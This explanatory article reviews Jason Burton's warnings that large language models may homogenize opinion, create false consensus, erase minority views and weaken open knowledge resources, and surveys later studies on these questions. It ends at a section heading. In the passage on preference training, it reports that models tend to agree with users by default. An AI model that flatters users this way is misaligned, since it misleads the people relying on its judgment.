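# Jason W. Burton's warnings that language models narrow opinion and weaken shared knowledge online

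## What Burton and his co-authors warned of, and why

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to reach better judgments or solutions than its members could alone. Prediction markets, Wikipedia and committees that work well all draw on it. Large language models (LLMs), which run ChatGPT and other chatbots, are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text. In September 2024 Jason W. Burton, then at Copenhagen Business School, and 27 co-authors published a perspective article in the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* on how LLMs may change the ability of groups to think and decide together. They saw real benefits but also four dangers: opinions growing alike, false impressions of consensus, minority views going missing, and people losing the motive to contribute to open resources such as Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

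This account of the article is based on its abstract, summaries from its authors' institutions, and an interview Burton gave soon after it was published.

### How the article came about

Burton is a psychologist by training. He finished his doctorate at Birkbeck, University of London, in 2022 and joined Copenhagen Business School the same year to study how people reason online and how platform design affects what they believe. In 2023 he began a six-month fellowship at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin.

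Burton told the podcast host Ross Dawson in *Jason Burton on LLMs and collective intelligence* that the article began at a research retreat in May 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. Five or six people formed a working group and came up with three ways of looking at LLMs. They could be seen as a product of collective intelligence (since they come out of text that countless people wrote), as a tool that groups might use, or as a threat. The group then wrote to others working on similar questions, and the list of authors grew to 28. Most worked at universities, but the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *How can we make the best possible use of large language models* (2024) also lists Google DeepMind, which builds LLMs, among the participating institutes.

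In the abstract of *How large language models can reshape collective intelligence*, Burton, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) write that LLMs are transforming how people aggregate, access and transmit information online. They end by calling for a closer look at the consequences, which is a modest conclusion, although their warnings are sometimes presented as findings.

### An LLM as a way of pooling what people wrote

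Much of the worry follows from how Burton understands LLMs. He described them to Dawson as a new aggregation mechanism, like a vote or an average. Companies collect text from the open web, where many people have written what they know and think. Training a system to predict that text compresses it into a statistical summary. When someone asks the system a question, the reply resembles the answer many people have given to similar questions. Burton called this "a kind of distilled form of crowdsourcing".

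Developers then usually add preference training, known technically as reinforcement learning from human feedback. They show a second group of people alternative answers, ask which they like better, and adjust the model towards the kind of answer those people choose. So a reply reflects both what people wrote and what other people liked to read. Burton values LLMs as devil's advocates and uses them to criticize his own arguments, but he has found that he must ask for honest criticism, because by default the model tends to agree with him. He saw a risk that more preference training could make LLMs worse at disagreeing if people prefer answers that confirm what they already believe.

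Anyone can inspect the rules of a vote or an average, but when a company doesn't disclose its LLM's training data, outsiders can't tell whose writing counted for how much.

Other researchers have tested the crowdsourcing idea. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* starts from earlier evidence that answers sampled from LLMs can approximate the spread of human answers in many opinion surveys. Burton's concern about losing minority views can still hold, because researchers recover that spread by sampling many answers, while a user usually reads one. Suppose that 70 of every 100 writers hold one view and 30 hold another. A model could reproduce both views in that proportion and still, if it favours the likeliest answer, give nearly every user the majority view.

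Another, more general objection is to summing up LLMs in an image at all. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists "lossy text-compression algorithms" and "the average of the internet, edited for tone" among slogans that can turn into folk theories, informal explanations that people act on. The caution is fair, because Burton's image gives a reason to expect common views to dominate, but it isn't enough to predict what a particular model will answer after preference training and in response to the user's own prompt.

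### The four warnings

Burton stated the first warning most clearly in the interview. If everyone turns to the same model, he said, it is "like consulting the same person for every question", and people's beliefs may grow alike. He granted that people prompt models differently and so get different advice, but pointed to experiments in which groups using LLMs still produced more similar work than groups without them. He was also worried because a few companies dominate the market and the cost of computing power keeps others out.

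This is usually called homogenization, which can mean a fall in the variety of what people write, think or believe. Burton worried about beliefs, but the experiments he mentioned measured what groups produced, and two people can write similar essays while holding different opinions. Burton and his co-authors also seem to have considered the matter unsettled, because the Max Planck Institute for Human Development lists how to avoid the homogenization of knowledge among their open research questions.

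Burton and his co-authors also warned that LLMs could promote false consensus, the impression that people agree more than they do, and pluralistic ignorance, a mistaken belief, shared by many in a group, that the majority accepts some norm or view. A related risk, Burton said in the press release, is that because LLMs learn from what is available online, minority viewpoints are "unrepresented" in their answers, which can create a false sense of agreement and marginalize some perspectives.

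The institutions' summaries differ on how strong the claim is. In the Lamarr Institute's *How Large Language Models Affect Social Collaboration*, Burton's statement is that minority views are "underrepresented", a much weaker claim than that they are absent. Carnegie Mellon University's *New Paper Articulates How Large Language Models Are Changing Collective Intelligence Forever* quotes him as saying that LLMs can sometimes overlook minority perspectives "or emphasize the most common opinions". Anyone testing the warning has to decide whether to look for views that are missing from answers, views that appear only rarely, or views that appear but get less emphasis than the majority's.

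The fourth warning is about the information commons, the openly readable knowledge that volunteers build and maintain together. The authors feared that LLMs could undermine people's motivation to contribute to Wikipedia and Stack Overflow, and that growing reliance on proprietary models might endanger the openness and diversity of what people can read. Burton describes LLMs as trained on text that people posted openly, so a drop in contributions could also leave developers with less new human writing to train on.

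Carnegie Mellon University adds a more familiar risk, that LLMs repeat and amplify false information from the web. The other four risks could all harm a group even if every answer its members received were accurate.

### The benefits and the recommendations

Burton and his co-authors also describe several benefits. Translation and writing assistance from LLMs can help people join discussions that language barriers would otherwise keep them out of. LLMs can also speed up the generation of ideas and support deliberation by supplying useful information, summarizing different opinions and helping to find points of agreement.

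Burton was most interested in deliberation. He told Dawson that adding participants to a public discussion brings in more knowledge but also makes the discussion noisier and slower. Software that sorts and summarizes contributions might ease this trade-off. He mentioned a co-author's work on LLMs tuned to write statements that people with different views could agree on, and said that such statements can also identify points of disagreement. But a summary could also smooth over a real dispute, which is one of the dangers. It may read much like a summary that brings out real common ground, and only the participants can tell which one they have been given.

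Burton and his co-authors asked for developers to be more transparent about how they create LLMs, including by disclosing the sources of their training data, and for external audits and monitoring. These proposals address some of the warnings better than others. An auditor could find that a model leaves out certain views, and a list of training sources might help explain why. But these measures wouldn't give programmers a reason to answer questions on Stack Overflow, or do much about beliefs growing alike if the cause is simply that many people consult the same well-made model.

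### Why variety matters to a group

A loss of variety is not necessarily harmful, since opinions also converge when people learn the right answer. The diversity prediction theorem is the best short explanation of when convergence hurts. As Scott Page of the University of Michigan sums it up, crowd error equals average error minus diversity.

Suppose that n people each estimate a quantity whose true value is θ. Call their estimates x₁ to xₙ and the mean of those estimates c. Then

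(c − θ)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − θ)² − (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − c)²

The left side is the crowd's squared error. The first term on the right is the average squared error of the members, and the second is the variance of their estimates. The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of numbers and requires no assumptions about psychology. Burton, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) use it in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision-making in online social networks* to explain why conversation sometimes helps a group and sometimes harms it. Talking can make each member more accurate, which lowers the first term, but it can also make their estimates more alike, which lowers the second. The crowd's error rises when the variance falls by more than the average squared error does.

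A small example shows how this might happen with a chatbot. The true value is 100, and four people guess 80, 90, 120 and 130. They then consult the same chatbot, and each moves their guess halfway to its answer.

| | No advice | Chatbot's answer is 110 | Chatbot's answer is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates | 80, 90, 120, 130 | 95, 100, 115, 120 | 90, 95, 110, 115 |
| Mean | 105 | 107.5 | 102.5 |
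| Average squared error | 450 | 162.5 | 112.5 |
| Variance | 425 | 106.25 | 106.25 |
| Crowd error | 25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

If the chatbot answers 110, all four people end up closer to the true value of 100. Taking the advice was also reasonable, because 110 is at least as good as any of their own guesses. Yet the crowd's error more than doubles. The original guesses lay on both sides of 100, so their errors largely cancelled out, but the chatbot pulled them all towards a number above 100.

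If the shared answer is 100, the variance falls by the same amount, but the crowd's estimate improves. Losing variety is therefore not enough to make the crowd less accurate. The effect also depends on how the shared source errs. Any answer between 85 and 105 would have helped the group. An answer of 90 is as wrong as 110, but it would have cut the crowd's error to 6.25 because it errs in the opposite direction from the group. A shared source does harm when it errs in the same direction as the group, but by more. This is a reason to take Burton's picture of LLMs seriously, since a system trained on what people wrote seems likely to share some of their mistakes.

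Adding more people does not necessarily help. Page's second formula gives the expected error of a crowd of n people as the square of their average bias, plus 1/n times their average variance (here, the scatter in each person's own errors), plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance between their errors. In a large crowd, the variance term almost disappears, which is the classic wisdom of crowds, but the covariance keeps nearly its full weight. A source that everyone consults can add to the covariance, and adding more users will not average out that part of the error.

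The theorem does not show that variety is good in itself, though enthusiasts sometimes use it that way. In a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Burton wrote that research on the theorem shows diversity to be as important to a group's accuracy as the average competence of its members. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) objects that ability and diversity play asymmetric roles in it. If every member is perfectly accurate, the crowd must be too, but no amount of disagreement guarantees an accurate crowd. For example, if the four people had guessed 60, 70, 140 and 150, the variance would have risen from 425 to 1,625 and the average error from 450 to 1,650, while the crowd's error would have stayed at 25.

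### What happened when Burton tried to protect variety

Before the article on LLMs, Burton tested whether software could preserve useful disagreement while people talked. He and his colleagues recruited 704 people in January 2021 and put them into 44 online networks of 16. Each network forecast ten coming events, such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by a given date. Participants made a first forecast, then revised it over four rounds in which they saw their network neighbours' forecasts. The connections stayed fixed in some networks, while in others an algorithm changed who saw whose forecasts. One version of the algorithm, called "polarize", shielded the people with the highest and lowest forecasts from influence and showed their views to people in the middle.

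Burton's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute reports that, on average, deliberation raised accuracy under the polarize algorithm and lowered it in fixed networks. The full paper is more cautious. The researchers' preregistered comparison of final accuracy between conditions found no significant difference (p = 0.503). In an additional analysis of how much each network changed between its first and last forecasts, the polarize networks did better than the fixed ones (p = 0.044), while the fixed networks' own loss of accuracy fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.058). The advantage disappeared when the researchers measured error in absolute instead of squared terms, and they acknowledged "some fragility in the result".

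They also ran simulations on 54 estimation tasks from older experiments. The polarize algorithm did best on 15 of them. An algorithm that pulled outliers towards the mean did best on 31 tasks, where the first guesses were heavily skewed. Protecting eccentric opinions seems to improve accuracy in some settings and reduce it in others, depending largely on how the first guesses are distributed.

Neither that experiment nor Burton's more recent one, with about 1,500 people, used an LLM. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (2026) describes the more recent experiment; Burton had by then moved to the University of Copenhagen. Participants found posts that attracted a lot of engagement interesting and insightful, but those posts were also more likely to leave them with more polarized and less accurate beliefs. The finding is about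 social media feeds, but it gives some support to the doubt about preference training, because people liked material that made their judgment worse.

### Among the other risks of AI

The harms Burton warns of can occur without deception and without AI systems escaping human control. Much of the debate about AI and public knowledge concerns deception, such as fabricated news, and another large debate concerns loss of control. The four people in the example had honest advice from a system that did what they asked, and they used it sensibly. Because no one is to blame for this kind of harm, it is hard to regulate and easy to overlook.

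Economists have modeled a version of the same problem. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) summarizes a theoretical model by Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which AI gives people advice tailored to their situation. Their decisions improve in the short run, but they put less effort into learning, which the community's stock of knowledge depends on. The model shows that sensible individual choices can deplete that stock, but data would be needed to judge how likely this is in practice.

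In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) draw on the history of institutions to reach a view much like Burton's. They compare large models to markets and bureaucracies, which also condense what many people know into a form that others can use. A price, for example, lets a buyer act without understanding how the product was made. Such summaries leave things out, sometimes with serious consequences. Central banks relied on a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, so they missed the instabilities behind the 2008 financial crisis.

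Farrell and colleagues are less pessimistic than Burton about homogenization. They agree that large models tend to be most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare, which could make culture more uniform. But they think people could design systems in which several models, each with a different perspective, argue with one another. Their argument from early 2025 that large models are not agents is now dated, because companies use such models as agents. The comparison with prices does not depend on that argument, and neither does their point about money, which bears on the fourth warning. Those who distribute information profit from getting it cheaply, those who produce it need to be paid, and each side depends on the other.

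Hila (2024) makes a different, philosophical case in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishing between having a belief from a reliable source and understanding the reasons for it. Nobody can understand the reasons for everything, so a commuter trusts the engineer who designed the bridge. This works as long as someone does understand them. Hila fears that reliable LLMs will remove the incentive to gain that understanding. Individuals would learn and check less, ignorance and error would then spread through institutions, and lower standards of justification would come to seem normal. On this account, the danger grows as the models become more reliable, because users have less reason to look into things themselves.

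Hila assumed that LLMs only pass on knowledge that people have already justified. That assumption no longer holds, because models now prove new theorems. The worry about understanding remains, though, because a person who accepts a correct proof without following it is still relying on somebody or something else. Hila also allows that the problem could correct itself, since people would have a new reason to think for themselves if the pool of reliable knowledge stagnated. That could well happen where mistakes are easy to notice, as in engineering. It is harder to see what would prompt the correction where the loss is a minority opinion that users never came across.

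## Whether shared models make people write and think alike

Burton's first warning was that relying on one LLM is like everyone consulting the same person. He based it partly on experiments in which groups converged despite using different prompts, and he was also concerned about the small number of suppliers. His older research gives another reason for concern. In the Dawson interview, he said that conversation can spread knowledge while preserving a group's diversity when people talk peer to peer, but can reduce diversity when one person in the network has a lot of influence. A chatbot that everyone consults would be in about the most central position possible in a network.

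Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, make a broad case for the warning. They trace the problem to training, because a model that learns to predict the next word favours likely continuations over unusual ones. Millions of people then see similar suggestions when they write or work something out, and some of the phrasing and reasoning stays with them. The effect might even reach people who never use a chatbot, since people who write to each other tend to match tone.

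Sceptics reply that similar wording need not mean similar ideas. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) accepts that language is converging but points out that people can express one idea in many ways, or use nearly the same words to make opposite points. He argues that most studies of homogenization haven't separated wording from ideas.

Different studies measure what answers models offer, how people write, what ideas they pursue, or what they believe. A narrow range of answers matters only if people adopt them. Researchers have the least evidence about belief, which is what Burton worried about.

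### What models offer

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured epistemic diversity, the range of distinct claims that a source gives its users. They asked 27 LLMs, released between late 2022 and 2025, about 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to K-pop. They phrased each request in 200 ways and collected 1.7 million responses. One program split the responses into about 70 million claims, and another grouped claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of the same fact counted as one. The researchers used up to 40 top Google results for each topic as a baseline.

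They scored each source with a formula that ecologists use to measure the diversity of species:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of claims that fall into group i. The score is the number of equally common groups that would give the same variety. Four groups with equal shares score 4, but if one group has 70% of the claims and the others have 10% each, the score drops to about 2.6.

Google search averaged 3,110 and GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, which makes search at least 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) incorrectly reported that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied than Google. The correct figure is about 16%. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers' sample captured a smaller share of the web's content than of the models' output.

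Retrieval, which lets a model draw on web pages before it answers, raised diversity by about 657 points from a base of 940. Larger models gave less diverse answers. Small models scored about 219 points higher than medium ones, and large models scored 186 points lower than medium ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more and so answer in fewer ways. If so, a user who switches to a larger model may get better answers while the public as a whole gets a narrower range of them.

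The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in local languages. The claims reflected the English articles more for five of eight countries, and the local ones more for none. Some lean toward the English articles is unsurprising because the researchers asked in English, but the questions were about each country's own history and public figures.

Sceptics can also point to the rise in diversity over the three years in every model family except Qwen, with the largest jumps in Gemma 3 and GPT-5. And the comparison with search favours search in one respect, because hardly anyone reads forty pages about a topic. If most people click on the first result, they read the same page. The study compares what the two sources contain, which may differ a good deal from what people read. A wider range of claims is not necessarily more accurate, either.

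Whether different companies' models resemble one another is a separate matter, and it bears on Burton's point about the few suppliers. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, collected at least 30 answers from each of 18 models to 279 open-ended prompts. They then compared the answers on 25 measures. Their likeness score is

N = (random distance − distance between models) / (random distance − distance within one model)

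A score of 1 means that answers from two different models are as alike as two answers from the same model, and a score of 0 means that they are no more alike than answers paired at random. The table gives some of the scores and the change in distance between models over three years of releases from five model families.

| Measure | Likeness between models (N) | Change in distance, 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
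| Overall meaning | 0.905 | −10.0% |
| Content, sentence by sentence | 0.805 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.700 | −39.8% |
| Shared wording (BLEU, a standard overlap score) | 0.341 | +1.2% |
| Opening formula | 0.115 | +85.1% |
| Closing formula | 0.101 | +169.0% |

So the models' answers contain much the same ideas in different words. The measures in the first two rows moved in opposite directions because they capture meaning differently. The overall score comes from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a whole text and mostly reflects its topic. When people rated how similar two answers were in meaning, their ratings correlated more strongly with the sentence-level measure (0.61) than with the embedding score (0.42). Several influential findings about homogenization are based only on embeddings.

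Over the same period, answers from a single model became less varied on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly. Wright and colleagues found a rise in diversity, but the two findings could both be right because the teams used different methods. Qiu and colleagues gave a model the same prompt repeatedly, while Wright's team varied the phrasing and counted claims. A model could repeat itself more when given an identical prompt and still cover more ground across 200 versions of it. This suggests that the number of models people use matters to Burton's worry, since a public spread across several would keep some variety that it would lose by settling on one. Qiu and colleagues studied small and lightweight models, though, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

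Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, go further in doubting the measurements. They challenge a 2025 paper by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, which described an "Artificial Hivemind" of models that all give similar answers. In its best-known example, Jiang's team asked 25 models for a metaphor involving time and reported that the answers fell into two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver.

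Schaeffer's team repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and found many more than two clusters. They also objected that Jiang's team had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which will almost always look different. When Schaeffer's team paired answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt, 20% to 32% of the pairs still passed the threshold for being alike. Much of the measured similarity therefore comes from answering the same question, but not all of it, because the original pairs passed two to three times as often. Jiang's team also collected no human answers to show how much similarity is normal.

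The reanalysis is only partly reassuring, however. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and 90.2% of the answers that Jiang's team shared, so a user who asks once will probably get it. The many rare answers show that the models can produce alternatives, and the researchers found that changing the prompt raised variety, but users would have to know to try that.

### How people write

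The evidence for convergence is strongest for style. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models*, examined more than 880,000 texts in three studies. Their main result comes from an experiment in which LLMs rewrote texts. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21% to 50%, while the core content survived. The experiment did not measure how much people's own writing has narrowed since ChatGPT.

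The researchers took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts of computer science papers, all written before ChatGPT's release, and had three LLMs, all now old, polish them. Llama 3 roughly halved the variance among the Reddit stories when asked simply to rephrase them, but raised the variance among the abstracts by about 23% when asked to fix their syntax and grammar.

The same team also tracked variance in Reddit stories, local news articles and paper abstracts from 2018 onwards. It declined in all three after ChatGPT's release, though in the abstracts it had already been falling for years and then fell faster. On Reddit and in the abstracts, the amount of AI-written text predicted later changes in variance. The researchers found no such link in the news articles, perhaps because editors already impose a house style. This is decent evidence that LLMs contribute to the decline, but it doesn't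 show how much of the decline they explain.

The claim that core content survived is weaker. It rests on embeddings, which gave most pairs of original and rewritten texts a similarity above 0.95. The ratings collected by Qiu and colleagues suggest that texts can score high on such measures and still differ in what they say. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found such differences when they gave three LLMs 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, along with an expert's comments. The students' own revisions had shifted the essays slightly and in various directions, while the LLMs' revisions shifted them further and mostly in one direction.

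One student concluded that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. A Claude Haiku model, told to edit only the grammar, reversed the student's meaning by writing that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits.

### What ideas people pursue

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared brainstorming ideas from 99 people with those from 99 separate LLM sessions, and the people's ideas were more varied. Giving each session its own persona made the LLM's ideas more varied, and ordinary personas worked better than creative ones. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) reports that an LLM's product ideas became sharply less varied when each came from a fresh session. This matters because separate users each start their own sessions. A model can avoid proposing a folding bicycle twice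 in the same conversation, but it has no record of having just proposed one to somebody else.

These experiments show what would happen if people simply copied the model's ideas, but people often don't. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), participants whose LLM asked them questions produced significantly more varied ideas than those whose LLM took the lead and answered in one go. An LLM that offered suggestions narrowed the ideas in the first experiment, which used a standard creativity test, but not in a follow-up about new products. The researchers guess that inventing a product makes people look for a real need, so they treat a suggestion as inspiration. Fiction may be different, since Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that stories written with AI-generated ideas were more alike.

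Burtch studied the question outside the laboratory, analyzing 61,565 submissions made from 2019 to mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where people compete to solve the same machine-learning problem. Code suits the question because wording and approach are easier to separate in code than in prose. Two programs can use different variable names and the same method, or the reverse.

Burton starts with a piece of trivia about seeds, the starting values that programs often set when they use random numbers. Programmers mostly regard the choice of seed as unimportant, and many have long picked 42, after a joke in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. By May 2026, 91.9% of the submissions that set a seed used 42, a share that rose much faster after ChatGPT's release.

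In the rest of the code, submissions to the same contest also grew more alike in their variable names and in how they loaded and plotted data. Calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge, and Burtch found no significant convergence in general approach, which he measured with an embedding built for code. The result held among contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT, so an influx of AI-reliant beginners doesn't explain it.

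Burtch thinks this happens because people specify some things when they prompt an LLM and leave the rest to the model. For example, a contestant who cares about the algorithm names one and lets the model choose the seed. People's work therefore converges on the model's defaults where they delegate and stays varied elsewhere. He also cites a 2026 randomized trial by Asirvatham and colleagues, in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing their ideas.

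The explanation is plausible, but the Kaggle result is weaker than it sounds. The average distance between submissions fell for wording, and the margin of error for approach was wide enough to include an equally steep decline. A second measure, the number of independent directions in which submissions vary, supports Burtch better, since it fell for wording and showed no sign of falling for approach. But in contests with more AI-written code, submissions were also closer together in approach, though the difference was about half as large as in wording.

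Kaggle also rewards people for standing out. Burtch expects more convergence of approach in routine programming, where a developer may want a bug fixed and not care how. As people hand over larger tasks, they could delegate more of the thinking too. He found that in contests with more similar submissions, scores dropped further when the organizers moved from public test data to hidden data, which hints at a possible harm from convergence. This is only a correlation, but it fits the point behind the diversity prediction theorem that shared errors don't cancel out.

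### What people believe

The experiments closest to Burton's fear measure something slightly different. Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to an LLM. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side. A shift from "for" or "against" to neutral narrows the range of positions that people express. But the participants chose how much to use the LLM, and those without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write. Heavy users were also more likely to report that the essay wasn't in their own voice, so their essays are doubtful evidence of what they thought.

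Jakesch, Naaman and colleagues found in 2023 that writing with an opinionated language model affected users' own views. This is a shift in the average view, which can happen with or without a loss of variety. Suppose four people rate a policy 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. If an assistant moves everyone up by one point, the average rises from 5 to 6 and they disagree as much as before. If it moves everyone halfway towards 7, the average also rises to 6, but the spread of their opinions halves. The average alone can't distinguish the two cases. If different people used assistants with opposite slants, their opinions might move further apart.

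Testing Burton's warning would take a measurement of how widely people's privately held opinions vary, before and after they start using the same model.

### Knowledge collapse

Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, describes how this might eventually lead to knowledge collapse, which he defines as a progressive narrowing, over time or from one technology to the next, of "the set of information available to humans". LLMs tend to cheaply produce what is typical in their training data. People can still seek out rarer knowledge, but only will if they think it is worth the extra cost. In Peterson's simulation, a 20% discount on AI-generated content left public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth than no discount did. This figure depends on the model's assumptions and isn't an estimate of anything that has happened.

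In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) use "knowledge collapse" differently, to mean the loss of incentive to learn described in their model. This could happen even if AI advice were extremely varied.

The comparison with Google is the most direct evidence so far on Peterson's idea, and it is mixed. Models have become more diverse, which counts against a progressive narrowing. But they remain less diverse than search, so the information people see could still narrow if they switch from search to chatbots faster than chatbots become more diverse. The lean towards English sources suggests that local knowledge might be among the first to be lost. The findings on writing style are barely relevant, since people who write alike can still know different things. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) adds the political consequence that the knowledge people can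 easily reach also influences which issues they regard as important.

Search may soon stop being a separate alternative, because search engines increasingly put an AI-written summary first. Wright and colleagues also warn that retrieval could lose its benefit if LLM-generated text comes to make up most of what models retrieve.

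## False consensus and the loss of minority views

Burton bases the warning about false consensus on the one about the loss of minority views, because readers who never come across a minority opinion may conclude that nearly everyone agrees.

False consensus and pluralistic ignorance are different mistakes. If someone thinks 95% of people support a policy when 70% do, they overestimate agreement but are right that most people support it. In pluralistic ignorance, many people are wrong about what the majority thinks, as when most people privately oppose a policy but assume that most others support it.

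### How an answer could mislead

The argument starts with the training text, which is uneven, as the models' lean towards English sources suggests. Preference training then favours answers that many people like. The user gets one fluent reply that doesn't show how many people hold each view, whereas a comment thread at least shows that people differ. Finally, people who feel outnumbered write less, so later models learn from text with even less dissent.

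The last step is known as the spiral of silence. The German political scientist Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann coined the term in the 1970s, drawing on her research on the 1965 West German election. According to the Free Speech Center's *Self-censorship and the spiral of silence*, she observed that people's willingness to voice an opinion depended on what they thought public opinion was. In her account, criticism from others discourages people from speaking. A chatbot can't shun anyone, so it could silence people only indirectly, by changing what they expect of each other.

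These steps lead more easily to false consensus than to pluralistic ignorance. If most of the training text comes from the larger side, readers may exaggerate its size but will still know which side is larger. To mislead them about that, most of the text would have to come from the smaller side. Suppose 30 people in 100 hold a minority view but post three times as often as the other 70. They write 90 posts to the majority's 70, and a model that repeats the most common view in its training text will show everyone the minority's opinion.

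### When opinion is split 70 to 30

Suppose the public is split 70 to 30, like the writers in the earlier example, and 100 people ask a model about the issue.

| How the model answers | Replies with only the majority view | Replies with only the minority view | What a reader learns about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the commonest view | 100 | 0 | Nothing |
| Answers in proportion | 70 | 30 | Nothing, since each reader sees one side |
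| Reports the split | 0 | 0 | That it is 70 to 30 |

If a model gives each view as often as people hold it, the minority view stays in circulation, but this doesn't prevent false consensus. If opinion is split 70 to 30 and 100 readers each take their reply for general agreement, 70 will overestimate the size of the majority and 30 will think the minority view is universal. They might discover the mistake if they compare replies. Reporting the split in each reply avoids both false consensus and the loss of the minority view, provided the model has the figures right.

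Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) ran a test close to this one in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B. When asked for a random number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, the same number that Burtch found spreading through Kaggle code.

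Yet GPT-4o could describe the 70/30 split correctly, which was easy because the prompt contained the figures. A harder test used 100 questions from Pew opinion surveys without giving the model the results. The researchers measured error as the share of answers that would have to change to match those Americans had given. When GPT-4o answered as 100 people, one at a time, the error was 0.46. When the researchers asked it directly how the public divides, the error fell to 0.22. So a model's simulated answers can leave out disagreement that the model can describe fairly well when asked directly, though 0.22 is still a large error.

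Burton suspected preference training, and the evidence partly supports him. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues compared, models trained to follow instructions were worse on average at matching a target split than their base models, which had only learned to predict text. But one of the three, Mistral, reportedly had no preference training, so other kinds of instruction training must contribute. There were also exceptions, such as the instruction-trained Llama model, which matched a 70/30 target almost exactly.

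Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), including Burton, tested language models on records from more than 208,000 participants in psychology experiments. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, they found that base models predicted people's responses better than the assistants built from them. The gap was small but grew over four generations of Qwen models, from an effect size of 0.02 to 0.16. Most of the experiments weren't about political opinion, so the results are only indirect evidence for Burton's warning.

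### Models that imitate a public

Most tests of whether models understate disagreement use silicon sampling, in which researchers describe a person to an LLM, have it answer survey questions as that person, and compare many such answers with those of real people. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) reports that the simulated answers varied less than real ones on all 27 World Values Survey questions it covered, and that on eight of them every simulated respondent gave the same answer.

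In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared people simulated by 28 LLMs with respondents to the 2024 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, on 52 attitude questions. The simulated people's opinions were much more closely linked to one another than real people's, and demographic traits accounted for more of the pattern. Such a simulated public could match the real split on every question and still leave out people who side with the majority on one issue and against it on the next. In the main tests of *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), every LLM also covered the range of real respondents less well than a crude method that drew each answer independently.

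Philosophers often disagree, which makes them a good test of whether language models preserve differences of opinion. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven LLMs the profiles of 277 professional philosophers and asked each model to answer 100 survey questions as each philosopher would. The real philosophers' answers had 1.4 to 2.4 times the variance of the models' answers. On ten questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer for every philosopher.

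The models also stereotyped specialists. In a survey of 1,785 philosophers, specialists in ancient philosophy were 26 percentage points more likely than others to favour an Aristotelian view of practical reason, but in the models' answers the difference was 69 points. When Shi and Haupt trained a Llama model on philosophers' preferred positions, it got better at reproducing how answers to different questions go together, but its answers became less varied and were unanimous on 15 questions. The comparison isn't quite even, because the real philosophers skipped 81% of the questions and may have had firmer views on those they answered.

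An accurate average can hide this loss. In *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025), the models' average agreement with 30 statements came within about nine percentage points of the averages for real physicists and philosophers of science, but the models' answers were less spread out. Statistical models can have the same problem. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026), LLMs kept about 84% of the variance in survey answers, while a standard statistical model kept 72%. Any method that makes its best guess about each person tends to lose the unusual answers.

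In *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026) tested conformity by having 12 LLMs play 341 people from an earlier experiment. Those people had rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, seen other participants' ratings, and had a chance to revise their own. People whose ratings were further from the others' tended to move more towards them, with a correlation of about 0.32. The correlation was higher for 11 of the 12 models, significantly so for eight, and around 0.5 for several. The models had only demographic details and personality scores for the people they were playing.

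These studies all measure how well models imitate people, not what readers come to believe. A model that imitates the public poorly can still describe public disagreement fairly well when asked.

### What readers conclude about other people

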